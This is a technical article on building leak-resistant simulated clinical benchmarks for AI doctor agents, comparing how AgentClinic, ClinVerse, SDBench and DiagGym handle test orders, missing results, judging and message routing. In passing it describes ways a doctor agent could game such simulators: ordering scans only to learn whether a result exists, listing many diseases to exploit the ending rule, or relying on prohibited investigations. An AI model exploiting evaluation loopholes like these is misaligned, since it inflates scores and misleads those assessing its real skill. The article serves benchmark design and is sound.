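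The way a record groups results can undermine these rules. A sample case in *AgentClinic*, also a pulmonary embolism, lists troponin and D-dimer together under "Blood Tests", so a measurement agent could easily return both in reply to a vague order. In another example from the same preprint, the doctor agent orders a basic metabolic panel, a standard set of tests for salts, sugar and kidney function. Four of the 11 values in the reply, including two liver enzymes, don't belong to that panel, and the blood sugar is missing. The extra values were unremarkable, but in a case of hepatitis they would have given the doctor agent a key finding without it ordering a liver test.

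An order for a panel is specific enough to answer, since a real laboratory also returns all of a panel's components. The designer can specify the tests in each panel and have the measurement agent return only those. If an order is vague, the agent should ask for the name of a test without listing the results on file, because that list would show which tests the real doctors thought worth doing.

Vague orders also distort scores. ClinVerse's test coverage score is the share of a case's recorded laboratory, microbiology and radiology results that the doctor agent retrieved. If a case has 40 such results and the measurement agent answers "all blood tests and scans" in full, the doctor agent gets 100% with one order. Repeated orders and orders for unrecorded tests don't raise the score, but it has no penalty for broad orders. SDBench charges for each test, using a language model to translate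 orders into standard US billing codes. The model found a code for more than 98% of orders. A designer could use the same codes to define what each order returns.

A fixed menu removes the need to interpret orders, but it can make choosing a test too easy. Zhu and colleagues gave their interactive agents seven possible requests, and "IMAGING" returned the first scan in the record. If the invented patient's first scan was a CT angiogram, a doctor agent that requested imaging to check for pneumonia would have received the report of the clot, even if it would otherwise have ordered a chest X-ray.

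### Lookup or language model

Interpreting an order and supplying the result are separate jobs, and a language model is better suited to the first. In VivaBench, one component matches the doctor agent's request to a label in the record, the program retrieves whatever is stored there, and another component turns it into a sentence. Chiu and colleagues offer two versions of the matching step. The deterministic version looks for labels with a similar meaning or the same keywords. The other uses a language model with a few worked examples, and should cope better with an order such as "a scan to look for a clot in the lungs".

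Both versions can pick the wrong label. A similarity search always returns a nearest match, so it needs a similarity cut-off below which the measurement agent reports no match. Otherwise an order for an echocardiogram might return electrocardiogram results, which have a similar name but record the heart's electrical activity.

Once the program has found the result, copying it is safer than having a language model rewrite it, because the model can change a number, add a comment or switch units. When Zhu and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write laboratory results itself, it used the hospital's unit in only 41–43% of them. Most of the mismatches were harmless because the two units gave the same number, but glucose was an exception. A normal glucose is about 90 in the unit common in the United States and about 5 in the one common in Europe, so a doctor agent that assumed the wrong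 unit would mistake a normal result for a medical emergency. The researchers told their larger gatekeepers which unit to use.

### Which value to return

Hospitals repeat many tests, and MIRA's record server returns only the earliest value so that the result doesn't reflect later treatment. That rule is not enough if the hospital first did the test late in the stay. For example, a liver panel first done on day five may show the effect of a drug the patient received on day two.

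Zhu and colleagues therefore add a time limit, following DiagGym. They keep the first result of each kind from 24 hours before admission to 24 hours after it, which excludes the day-five liver panel. The limit also leaves the simulator without results for more tests, so a designer who sets a narrow window needs a better way to respond when a result is missing.

### How an interpretive phrase gives away the diagnosis

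A scan report can describe what the images show or name the disease that explains it. The table gives three ways to word the invented patient's CT report. In CT angiography, the patient receives a dye that fills the arteries, so a clot appears as a gap in the dye, which radiologists call a filling defect.

| Wording | What the doctor agent still has to do |
|---|---|
| "Filling defect in a pulmonary artery" | Know that a filling defect there usually means a clot |
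| "Filling defect consistent with embolism" | Put the phrase together with the artery's name |
| "Acute pulmonary embolism" | Copy the diagnosis |

ClinVerse drops the radiologist's conclusion, but this helps only if the report's findings section is purely descriptive, and often it isn't. In the sample case from *AgentClinic*, the CT's "Findings" entry reads "Acute segmental pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe". The correct diagnosis is "Pulmonary Embolism", so a doctor agent that repeats the report gets full credit.

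The same thing may have happened in the ClinVerse consultation that Chen and colleagues print. The doctor agent ordered an MRI of the brain, and the laboratory physician reported several abnormal spots "consistent with infarction". The doctor agent then diagnosed cerebral infarction, a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The researchers shortened the reports for printing, so the phrase may come from their summary rather than the original record. If the doctor agent read it, the laboratory physician had already done the last step of the diagnosis.

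A radiologist in a clinic would interpret the scan, so an interpretive phrase in a report that the doctor agent ordered is not a leak. A benchmark that tests which scans the agent orders can keep the report's conclusion, but if it tests how well the agent interprets findings, its designers should remove the conclusion and have someone check the findings section for the name of the disease and phrases such as "consistent with" and "suggestive of". Reference ranges and marks for abnormal values, which ClinVerse includes in its reports, are less of a problem because real laboratories print them too, and an abnormal result such as a raised D-dimer still has several possible causes.

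### Three replies for a missing test

| Reply | Simulators that use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | AgentClinic; VivaBench for standard blood tests | A false normal result can rule out the right disease |
| "Not available" | MIRA; AI Hospital; VivaBench for other tests | Shows which tests the real doctors did |
| A generated value | SDBench; DiagGym; ClinVerse | Can mislead the doctor agent or point too clearly to the diagnosis |

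Under the prompt in *AgentClinic*, the measurement agent "can respond with Normal Readings" if its data lack the requested result. This simple rule is probably right for many tests, but it is dangerous for any test that doctors use to exclude a disease. Suppose the hospital had sent the invented patient straight to CT angiography without measuring her D-dimer. A doctor agent that ordered a D-dimer would receive a normal result, which is good evidence against a clot, and might reasonably decide that she didn't need the scan. The prompt also permits the normal reply without requiring it, so a language model might invent a value instead.

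When a test is missing from the case, VivaBench returns normal results only for standard laboratory values, with their reference ranges. This is easier to defend because its cases come from published reports, which often leave out unremarkable blood results. For other missing investigations, including scans, it replies "not available", which Chiu and colleagues chose to prevent information leakage.

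Nori and colleagues started with "Not Available" but dropped it because they thought it leaked information. In their pilot studies, it revealed which requests were off the path to the diagnosis and discouraged reasonable alternatives. The two groups seem to have different kinds of information in mind. "Not Available" reveals that the real doctors never did the test, even though it gives no result, true or false.

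### The missingness cue

Doctors order tests based on what they suspect, so the tests in a record reflect their suspicions and, later, what they knew. A missingness cue is a hint about the diagnosis that comes from the presence or absence of tests in the record.

Its strength is easy to calculate in a hypothetical benchmark where 10% of patients have a pulmonary embolism. Suppose the record contains CT angiography for 80% of those patients and for 10% of everyone else. If the doctor agent orders the scan and gets any result at all, the probability of a clot before it reads the result is

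(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%.

If the reply is "not available", the probability is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 2.4%.

The doctor agent started at 10%, and it learns a great deal from the reply without seeing an image. In a real emergency department, ordering the scan would produce an image. An agent in training could learn to exploit this difference by ordering scans just to see whether a result exists.

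A default of "normal" partly hides the cue, since the doctor agent can't tell a recorded normal result from an invented one. But it would return a clear scan for the fifth of patients whose clot the hospital found in some other way. Generated values hide the cue only if they look like recorded ones, with the same units and the same marks for abnormal results. ClinVerse avoids such differences by putting recorded and predicted results into the same structured format.

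### Predicted values against missing ones in ClinVerse

ClinVerse fills in missing results with ClinLab, a small language model that Chen and colleagues trained to predict a result from the rest of the case. They compared this with a version that returned an empty result.

| Reply to an order for a missing test | Right broad category of disease | Right specific diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Value predicted by ClinLab | 35.58% | 31.73% |
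| Empty result | 39.17% | 31.91% |

Without ClinLab, doctor agents scored 3.6 points higher on the broad category and almost the same on the specific diagnosis. Chen and colleagues suggest that the empty results may have been a missingness cue. This fits the scores, because learning that nobody tested the heart could steer a doctor agent toward another organ without telling it which disease of that organ to choose.

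The rival explanation is that the predicted values were sometimes wrong and misled the doctor agent. This fits equally well, since a falsely abnormal heart test would steer the agent toward the wrong organ. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers don't name the doctor agent in this experiment or report the spread between runs, but in their main comparison the standard deviation for the broad category was usually 2 to 3 points.

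In another experiment, they replaced 10% or 20% of a case's recorded values with ClinLab's predictions. The doctor agent's accuracy rose slightly. For the broad category, it went from 26.0% with no values replaced to 26.4% with 10% replaced and 28.3% with 20%. For the specific diagnosis, it went from 12.4% to 13.2% and 14.6%. The changes are small enough to be noise, but they give no evidence that the predictions misled the agent, which should have lowered its accuracy.

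That evidence covers only tests that the hospital had done. Chen and colleagues trained ClinLab on such tests by hiding one laboratory result from a case and having the model predict it from everything else. A test that doctors saw no reason to order may be harder to predict, and nobody can check the prediction because no true value exists. On recorded tests, ClinLab's median error was 3.7%, and it identified 77% of abnormal results, compared with 69% for the best general-purpose model they tried. They don't report how often it turned a normal result into an abnormal one, which is a concern because they trained it on every abnormal result but only a sample of the normal ones.

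ClinLab may also predict results with hindsight, because "everything else" in its training included the patient's diagnoses, medicines and hospital course. For the invented patient, it would predict a missing D-dimer from a file that names the clot and records the apixaban. If such predictions point to the diagnosis more clearly than real results do, replacing recorded values with them would raise accuracy, as it may have done here. Some predictions could then mislead the doctor agent while others help it too much, and the two faults could offset each other.

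A further experiment could measure the cue by giving the doctor agent the opening text and a list of the tests in the record, without any results, and asking for a diagnosis. Any improvement over the opening text alone would have to come from the list. Finding out whether predicted results mislead the doctor agent requires the controller to log which results are predictions, so that a reviewer can examine the cases where the agent changed its diagnosis after reading one. Chen and colleagues call for this kind of analysis.

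### Whether the generator may see the diagnosis

SDBench's gatekeeper has the final diagnosis when it invents a finding. So does the generator in DiagGym, which Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, built to train doctor agents. They write each result as

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ, *B*).

Here *a*ₜ₊₁ is the test the doctor agent has ordered, *E*ₜ is the list of earlier tests and results, and *B* is a patient profile with the complaint, history and final diagnosis. The generator Φ is a language model trained on real hospital records to write the next result, *e*ₜ₊₁. The doctor agent also has *E*ₜ, but its description of the patient leaves out the diagnosis.

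A generator of test results needs some information about the diagnosis, because real results depend on the disease. Suppose an echocardiogram shows a strained right heart in 40% of patients with a pulmonary embolism and 5% of other patients with the same symptoms. A good generator would report strain in 40% of the embolism cases. The test wouldn't help the doctor agent distinguish embolism from other causes if the generator reported strain in only 5% of those cases, while a rate of 95% would make it far more informative than a real echocardiogram and leak the diagnosis.

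Generated results can therefore err in both directions, and checking each one for plausibility won't reveal the error. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o check whole sequences of results for contradictions, and 96.9% of DiagGym's passed, compared with 88.8% of those from the general-purpose model DeepSeek-v3. A generator that gave every patient a textbook result would also do well on that check. Qiu and colleagues also compared the spread of numerical results with that of real data, which is more informative here. DiagGym's normalized variance was 4.65, against 5.31 for real results, so its patients' results were a little too alike.

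### What HindAudit found about generated results

Zhu and colleagues directly measured how much generated laboratory results reveal about the diagnosis. They tested six generators. Two of these, DiagGym and a small model of their own, were trained on hospital records. The other four were general-purpose models prompted to act as gatekeepers in the style of SDBench. A generator could receive the patient's discharge history with or without the final diagnosis, or only the patient's sex and main complaint.

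They then trained statistical judges on real laboratory results to predict which of 50 diagnosis groups a patient belonged to, and applied them to generated results for 460 cases. If a generator leaks the diagnosis, the judges should predict the group more accurately from its results than from real ones.

That did not happen with any generator. Adding the diagnosis to the history raised a judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and for the prompted gatekeepers the effect was too small to measure. This is probably because a discharge history already points strongly to the diagnosis. Removing the history as well had a small but consistent effect, lowering the average probability that the judge gave to the right group by 1.4 to 5.9 points. Deleting the diagnosis from the generator's prompt therefore achieves very little if the discharge history stays in.

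The larger effect was in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much of the real diagnostic signal survives in generated results:

retention = (*p*_sim − *c*) ÷ (*p*_real − *c*).

The judge gives the right group an average probability of *p*_sim when it reads generated results and *p*_real when it reads real ones. Guessing among 50 groups gives *c* = 1/50, or 0.02. A retention of 1 means that the generated results are as informative as the real ones, a lower value means that they are less informative, and a higher value would suggest a leak. For one gatekeeper on a group of cases described below, *p*_sim was 0.110 and *p*_real was 0.264, so

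retention = (0.110 − 0.02) ÷ (0.264 − 0.02) = 0.090 ÷ 0.244 = 37%.

The table gives retention across all diagnosis groups when the generators were given the history and the diagnosis but no earlier test results. The linear judge adds up the evidence from each value separately. The boosted judge uses decision trees, which can combine several values, and its input also includes which results the generator marked as abnormal.

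| Generator | Retention, linear judge | Retention, boosted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 43% |
| Prompted gatekeeper, Phi-4 (14B) | 20% | 49% |
| Prompted gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-72B | 27% | 62% |
| Prompted gatekeeper, Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 58% |
| DiagGym, trained on hospital records | 72% | 76% |

The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge, but both judges rated DiagGym well above every prompted gatekeeper. The 72B gatekeeper was not clearly better than the 32B one, so a larger model may not solve the problem. Training on real records probably helps because the generator learns how results vary from patient to patient. DiagGym might also have memorized some of the test patients, but it retained 70% on 225 cases its developers kept out of training.

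### When weaker results raise the score

If generated results carry less information than real ones, doctor agents should do worse with them. Most of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues could not show whether this happens, because the doctor agents made so little use of laboratory results. Their 14B agent was right in 20.7% of cases with real results, 19.3% with generated ones and 19.6% with none.

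The researchers then looked at 175 cases from eight diagnosis groups, such as kidney failure and hepatitis, that doctors can usually diagnose with blood and urine tests. In these cases a 32B agent did use the test results, and it did better with the gatekeeper's results than with the real ones. Its five best guesses included the right group 8.0 percentage points more often (95% interval 2.3 to 13.7), even though the gatekeeper retained only 37% of the signal in these cases. Its first guess was right 1.7 points more often, which could easily be chance.

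They suspect the cause is what they call typicalization, which means replacing an unusual result with the one textbooks lead a reader to expect. For instance, most patients with a urinary infection have a raised white cell count, but some have a normal one, and a gatekeeper given the diagnosis may report a raised count for them too. When a real result was normal but most patients with the same diagnosis had an abnormal one, the 32B gatekeeper wrote an abnormal result 61% of the time if it had the history and diagnosis, and 39% if it had only the sex and complaint.

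This could reconcile the two findings. A doctor agent looks for a few decisive values, and typicalization makes those values clearer than they were in the real patient. The linear judge weighs up to 300 kinds of result, most of which the gatekeeper reproduces poorly. Zhu and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. They didn't test whether the gatekeeper wrote the results that this particular doctor agent would have predicted, which is possible because both ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. Running the two roles on different models can reduce that risk.

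The finding is also statistically fragile. The researchers chose the subset after the main test had failed and did not correct for the number of comparisons, although they fixed the list of groups before looking at the agent's results for each group. Their experiment with the agent also changed the history and the diagnosis together. In the three gatekeepers they tested with the history alone, typicalization was only about two to three points lower than with both, so the history probably matters more than the diagnosis here too.

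These tests covered only laboratory panels. A blood result is a number and a unit, which leaves little room for a hint, but a scan or biopsy report is free text that a gatekeeper can word in ways that favour the diagnosis it knows. Leaks may therefore be larger for scans. Zhu and colleagues also tested no proprietary models and warn against applying the retention figures to frontier models. SDBench's gatekeeper, o4-mini, could be better or worse than the ones they tested. The physicians who reviewed its replies found no leaked diagnosis, but someone reading one reply at a time would have no reason to object to a typical result.

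### The missing echocardiogram

The invented patient's record marks her echocardiogram as "not done". This heart ultrasound could have shown strain on the right side of the heart, which a large clot in the lungs can cause, or a normal-looking heart, which is often the case with a smaller clot.

| Reply to the order | Likely effect on the doctor agent |
|---|---|
| "Normal" | It may consider a large clot less likely, on no evidence |
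| "Not available" | It may infer that the real doctors weren't worried about her heart |
| Generated from the full record | It will probably read about a strained right heart and think of a clot before ordering a D-dimer or CT |
| Generated from her sex and complaint | It may read about heart failure, which also causes breathlessness, and follow the wrong lead |

For a benchmark, it is best if the reply doesn't depend on the case. The designer can publish a menu of tests that the simulated hospital offers, identical for every patient, and leave the echocardiogram off it. A doctor agent that orders one anyway gets the reply "This hospital can't do that test today", even if the patient's record contains an echocardiogram, so the reply doesn't reveal whether the patient had the test. It would be fair not to count the order as a turn, since it was reasonable. Leaving out the echocardiogram does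 little harm in the invented case, because the D-dimer and CT angiography are enough to settle the diagnosis, but the designer has to remove cases that depend on an echocardiogram.

The menu works perfectly only if every record contains every test on it, which can exclude many cases. When Zhu and colleagues required just five laboratory panels in one experiment, only 721 of 2,747 test cases qualified. A designer who can't lose that many cases can generate the missing results, run the benchmark a second time with "not available" in their place, and publish both scores. A large gap between the scores would show that the handling of missing tests affects the result, though not which score is closer to the truth.

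A training environment needs generated results more, since a doctor agent that practises on thousands of cases will order many tests that were never done. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the generator only what was known when the patient arrived, where possible. A stricter version gives it only what the doctor agent has already seen. An echocardiogram ordered before the CT would then be based on the patient's breathlessness and whatever else she has said, so it could not reveal the clot. After the CT, the generator could write a report that fits the clot. But an early echocardiogram may show heart failure that the patient never had, and the doctor agent could not tell that the report was invented.

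For a few common tests, a designer can avoid this by using published frequencies. A program given the diagnosis decides at random whether the patient's right heart is strained, using the probability found in real patients with a pulmonary embolism. A language model given only that result then writes the echocardiogram report. Some simulated patients with a clot will therefore have a normal echocardiogram, as some real ones do. This method needs a separate figure for each pair of disease and test, so it would be impractical for every test a doctor agent might order.

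However the designer generates the echocardiogram, the simulator should save it with the case after the first order. Otherwise two doctor agents could get different findings for the same patient, and an agent that repeats the test could see the strain disappear. The controller's log should mark the result as generated, but the report that the doctor agent reads should look like any other.

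## Setting up the moderator and the message routing

A simulator needs one part to recognise the doctor agent's test orders, such as an order for an echocardiogram, and send them to the measurement agent. Another part has to decide at the end whether the doctor agent's diagnosis is right. Either part could be called a moderator, since the word can mean someone who runs a discussion or someone who judges it. The part that routes messages has to read everything the doctor agent writes but never needs the correct diagnosis. The part that judges only has to compare the doctor agent's final answer with the correct diagnosis.

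In *AgentClinic*, the moderator only judges, after the dialogue has ended. In ClinVerse, a controller directs the consultation and a separate judge scores it afterwards. A moderator that does both jobs has the answer, reads every message and writes replies, so it can leak the diagnosis even if the patient and measurement agents work perfectly.

### Why the judge should stay silent until the end

Suppose one combined role runs the invented patient's consultation. After a few questions, the doctor agent puts the probability of pneumonia at 50%, pulmonary embolism at 30% and heart failure at 20%. It writes "I think this is pneumonia", and the combined role replies "Not yet, keep investigating".

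If the role would have accepted a correct answer, this reply rules out pneumonia. The probability of an embolism rises to

30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%,

although the doctor agent has learned nothing more about the patient. If it can keep guessing, it will be right in 50% of such cases after one guess, 80% after two and 100% after three.

Nori and colleagues prevent this in SDBench by letting the doctor agent submit a diagnosis only once. The agent could still submit several guesses at once, such as "pneumonia, embolism or heart failure", but their scoring rubric fails an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. A yes-or-no moderator needs a similar instruction.

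Error messages can also give the doctor agent hints. If it submits "a clot" and the reply is "Please be more specific", it can infer that it is close, especially if "an infection" would have been rejected outright. "That test isn't relevant here" also reveals something about the case. An error message should describe only problems with the form of the doctor agent's message, such as a missing test name, which are all that a controller without access to the case record can detect.

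The rule for ending a consultation can also reveal the answer. If a program ends the run as soon as the doctor agent mentions the right disease, an agent that writes "I'll order a CT to rule out pulmonary embolism" would get credit for a diagnosis it hasn't made. While the consultation continues, the agent could conclude that every disease it has mentioned is wrong, and in training it might learn to mention as many as possible. ClinVerse ends a consultation only when the doctor agent submits a final diagnosis or reaches the interaction limit, and neither event depends on the correct answer.

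If the doctor agent keeps notes from case to case, even a verdict given after a case ends can leak into a later run of the same case. Chen and colleagues ran each evaluation five times on 100 cases, a sensible way to measure random variation. A designer who repeats cases like this should clear the agent's notes between runs or withhold the verdicts.

### Routing a message in ClinVerse

ClinVerse's controller gives the doctor agent the opening text and then repeats the same steps on every turn:

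1. The doctor agent chooses an action, which can be a question for the patient, an order for an examination or test, or a final diagnosis.
2. The controller checks that the action is valid.
3. It sends a question to the observable patient or an order to the laboratory physician.
4. The patient's draft answer goes through the self-check. The laboratory physician looks up the result or, if the record has none, gets a prediction from ClinLab.
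5. The controller returns the answer to the doctor agent and adds it to the consultation's history.
6. It logs which facts the patient revealed and which results the laboratory physician returned. The doctor agent can't see this log.

A final diagnosis goes to the judge instead, which scores it together with the log.

The doctor agent acts through tool calls, so the controller doesn't have to work out from free text whether a message is a question or an order. This makes routing more reliable, but a model that writes invalid calls may look like one that doesn't attempt to order tests. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, retrieved only 0.6% of the recorded tests, compared with 40.8% for Qwen3-32B. It still named the right broad category of disease in 28.2% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues suggest that Lingshu relied on prior knowledge or on the opening information.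 A log of rejected actions would show whether it also attempted test orders that failed.

In the consultation with the stroke patient, the doctor agent took eight turns before its diagnosis, four with the patient and four with the laboratory physician. On the fifth turn it ordered a metabolic panel, heart markers and markers of inflammation together, and the reply combined recorded results with ClinLab's predictions. Each result needs its own log entry, because a single entry for the whole message would not show which values were recorded and which were predicted.

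The log supplies the scores for history-taking and test coverage, as well as a third score for abnormal results:

*R*_abnormal = (abnormal results that the doctor agent retrieved) ÷ (all abnormal results in the record).

The test scores count only laboratory and microbiology results. In the stroke consultation, the doctor agent collected 15.9% of the patient's undisclosed information by weight, 40.9% of the recorded tests and 11.1% of the abnormal results. The last figure is low, but it excludes the MRI scan that led to the diagnosis. In a case recorded as pneumonia, the doctor agent retrieved 91.7% of the tests and every abnormal result, then diagnosed heart failure. These scores measure how much evidence the agent collected, so its diagnosis has to be judged separately.

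### Messages that contain a question and an order

A doctor agent may write "Does your calf hurt? REQUEST TEST D-dimer". If the controller only searches for the ordering phrase, it will send the whole message to the measurement agent, and the patient agent will never receive the question. If the controller instead sends the whole message to both agents, the patient agent may respond to the order by inventing a D-dimer result.

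SDBench's basic prompt forbids mixing questions and tests in one turn but allows several questions or several tests, each in its own tag. This rule also affects the cost that SDBench reports alongside accuracy. A series of questions counts as one $300 physician visit, which ends when the doctor agent orders a test. An agent that asks about the calf, orders a D-dimer and then asks about travel is therefore charged for two visits. If it could include the travel question with the test order, it might avoid the second fee.

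A controller can reject a mixed message or split it. Rejection is simpler, and it reveals nothing if the error message is always the same, but it penalizes models that are bad at following formats. Splitting is fairer when the aim is to compare diagnostic skill. The controller sends each role only its own part and counts two actions against the turn limit, so mixing gives no advantage. An ordinary program can split messages that use tags or tool calls, but splitting free text requires a language model, which may divide it in the wrong place.

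A final diagnosis needs a stricter rule. If the doctor agent writes "DIAGNOSIS READY: pulmonary embolism. Has she flown recently?", the controller should end the consultation and ignore the question. Otherwise the agent could give a diagnosis, learn another fact and try to revise it.

### Who should see the shared history

The easiest way to build a simulator is to show every role the same transcript. The agent playing the invented patient would then see her D-dimer result as soon as the doctor agent did. This can distort the rest of the consultation, even though it is not a leak. If the doctor agent asked how she felt, the patient agent might say, "Worried. A D-dimer of 2,400 after a long flight sounds like a clot."

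That answer discloses no hidden fact, but the patient agent has used its own medical knowledge to connect two findings, which was the doctor agent's job. Leaks also become harder to find, because a reviewer who sees a test result in the patient's message has to check whether the controller had already released it.

It is safer to give each role only the history it needs.

| Role | History it should receive |
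|---|---|
| Doctor agent | The opening text, its own messages and every reply |
| Patient agent | Its own conversation with the doctor agent |
| Measurement agent | The current order, plus earlier findings if it has to generate a consistent result |
| Controller | Every message, for routing and logging |
| Moderator | The doctor agent's final diagnosis |

With this arrangement, the patient agent learns about the clot when the doctor agent tells her, as a real patient usually would in an emergency department. Sharing results with her directly is realistic if the simulated hospital lets patients read their results online, or if the case covers several days and a nurse could have told her. In either case, the designer should add the result to the patient's facts in plain language, with the time she learned it.

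The measurement agent's history matters less when the agent only looks up results. If a language model generates the results, the designer should choose which earlier findings the model sees rather than rely on a shared transcript.

Published descriptions don't always specify which agents see which information. Chen and colleagues keep unrevealed results from the observable patient, but they don't say whether it receives them once they are released. A designer who reuses AgentClinic or another simulator with public code should trace a test result and a patient's answer through the program and note every role whose history each one enters.

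### Comparing ways to judge the diagnosis

AgentClinic's moderator gives a yes-or-no verdict, which makes the score easy to understand. It is less clear how the moderator should treat a partly correct answer, because the verdict doesn't show how correct an answer must be to get a yes.

In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues generally reuse a benchmark's original judging prompt where one exists, so they probably kept AgentClinic's yes-or-no question. For almost all their open-ended datasets, they had two language models judge each answer to reduce the effect of one model's biases. They noticed that some newer judges had enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. Such a judge can give credit to a doctor agent that is right when the reference is wrong, but changing the judge can then change what counts as correct. A designer with two judges can have a physician read the answers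 on which the judges disagree.

In SDBench, Nori and colleagues use the language model o3 as a judge that scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The judge has the full case file and a rubric written by physicians. The rubric covers the disease, its cause, its site in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. An answer scored 4 may lack a secondary detail, but the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. An answer scored 3 has a major error that would change the tests the patient needs or their outlook.

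They checked this judge against in-house physicians on 56 diagnoses from their best doctor agent and 56 from human participants. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 for the agent's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses and agreed on the other 96%. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when most answers are correct. If two graders each accept 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance, and 95% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.72. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge was too strict, so SDBench may slightly understate accuracy. But the sample is small, and physicians from outside the organisation might agree with the judge less often.

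ClinVerse replaces the language model with fixed rules. The doctor agent's diagnosis and the reference are both ICD-10 codes, and the judge compares them at two levels. The broad score is 1 if both codes belong to the same block, which is a group of related diseases, and 0 otherwise. The specific score is 1 if their first three characters match. If the reference is pulmonary embolism, any code beginning with I26 scores 1 on both.

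Chen and colleagues chose rules because model judges can be biased and sensitive to their prompts, while expert review is expensive. Rules always give the same pair of codes the same score, at almost no cost, which helps greatly in training. A doctor agent also can't raise its reward by learning a writing style that a model judge would score higher.

Fixed rules can misjudge an answer because codes don't always follow clinical importance. The invented patient probably has a clot in her leg as well as her lung. A doctor agent that recognises both but submits the code for the leg clot gets zero on both scores, because that code belongs to another block. A similar problem may have affected the sepsis cases in ClinVerse, where Qwen3-32B got the right category in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 71% for heart failure. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection, and an agent that names the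 infection will often submit a code from a different block. Qwen3-32B may also have missed the sepsis, or the record may not have contained enough evidence for it.

A model's code score also depends on its ability to choose codes. Chen and colleagues gave models the complete case and the correct block, and asked for the three-character category. GPT-5.6-Luna got 73% right, but Baichuan-M2-32B got 14%, lower than its 19.2% in ordinary consultations. More information shouldn't make a diagnosis harder, so Baichuan probably had trouble following the constraint.

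The judges would probably disagree about the doctor agent's answer in the stroke consultation. The agent submitted "cerebral infarction", coded I63, while the reference code, I63.239, also specifies the carotid artery.

| Judge | Likely verdict on "cerebral infarction" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no model | Uncertain, perhaps yes | It names the stroke but not the cause, and the judge has no stated threshold |
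| SDBench's graded judge | Incorrect, with a score of 3 | A narrowed carotid artery can need surgery, so the missing cause could change treatment |
| ClinVerse's rules | Correct on both scores | Both codes begin with I63, and the rules ignore the rest |

Only the last verdict is on record, and a lenient grader could give the answer a 4. ClinVerse's rules are good enough for testing whether a doctor agent can recognise a stroke, but the graded judge is better for testing whether the agent's diagnosis would lead to the right treatment, because its threshold is based on that question.

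The graded judge is therefore a sensible default for a benchmark, provided that physicians check a sample of its verdicts for each new set of cases. Fixed rules suit training, where a doctor agent may need thousands of verdicts and a few unfair ones matter less. Either way, the controller should save the final diagnosis word for word, not just its code or score, so that other researchers can judge it again by a different standard.

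## Testing a finished simulator for leaks

A careful division of roles can still fail once the program runs. A coding mistake may put the whole case record into the patient agent's prompt, or the controller may send the patient agent a result meant only for the doctor agent. Designers have to test the finished simulator, with every role running, before they publish any scores. The table lists five tests in a sensible order.

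| Test | Result that suggests a leak | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each fact to the role that first revealed it | A fact comes from a role that doesn't own it | A lucky guess |
| Question each role for facts it should not hold | The role states the fact | A lucky guess |
| Switch off the measurement agent | Accuracy barely falls | The history is enough, or the doctor agent ignores results |
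| Compare with the opening text alone and with full information | The interactive score is close to either one | A revealing opening, or very good questions |
| Swap the model behind a role | The score rises with one patient model | Clearer answers, or chance |

### Tracing each fact to its source

Tracing comes first because a correct diagnosis doesn't show how the doctor agent reached it. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases in CliniCARE-Bench. Up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited. Breaking such a rule is the AI system's fault and a leak is the simulator's, but scoring only the verdict would reveal neither problem.

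The procedure uses the sorted case record and a set of ordinary consultations:

1. Compare every message that the doctor agent receives with every fact in the record, including facts that belong to other roles.
2. For each fact, note the role and the turn that first revealed it.
3. Check that this role owns the fact and, for a test result, that the doctor agent had already ordered the test.

Chen and colleagues built fact identifiers and a controller log into ClinVerse, which provide much of what a leak test needs, but a log designed for scoring can miss leaks. If the program compares the patient's replies only with the patient's own facts, it will not record a D-dimer that the patient mentions.

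The table traces a hypothetical run with the invented patient, using the identifiers from her sorted record.

| Turn | Who answered | Facts revealed for the first time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient agent | F4, when it started | Allowed |
| 2 | Patient agent | F5, the flight; F10, the D-dimer | F10 is a leak |
| 3 | Measurement agent | F8, the pulse; F9, the calf measurement | Allowed |
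| 4 | Measurement agent | None; it repeats the D-dimer | Allowed |
| 5 | Measurement agent | F11, the CT result | Allowed |

The leak share is

(facts that a role revealed without owning them, or before the order that should release them) ÷ (all facts revealed after the opening text).

Here it is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. Only the first disclosure counts. The doctor agent ordered the D-dimer properly on turn 4, so a count based on the latest source would show no leak.

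Averaging over facts can make a leak problem look small. If 100 runs reveal six facts each and ten of those runs contain one leak each, only 1.7% of the revealed facts are leaks, although 10% of the runs are affected. If the leaked fact is always the CT result, those ten runs are weak evidence of the doctor agent's skill. Both figures are worth publishing, along with the number of correct diagnoses that followed a leak.

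A program can search a transcript for a leaked number such as 2,400, but finding a paraphrased leak takes a language model or a person. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of simulated GP consultations, two senior physicians audited 32 dialogues, two from each of the 16 models under test. Sampling every model is a good idea because different doctor agents provoke different answers. The physicians checked whether the clinical information in each patient message agreed with the source record, but a patient agent that recited its real D-dimer result would pass that check. They also judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each message, which might catch the D-dimer leak, and accepted 93.8% of messages. To look for leaks, a human or model auditor needs a list of what the patient agent may know to compare with the transcript.

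Tracing covers only what the doctor agents asked. If none of them asked the patient agent about a scan, the transcripts can't show how it would have answered.

### Questioning each role

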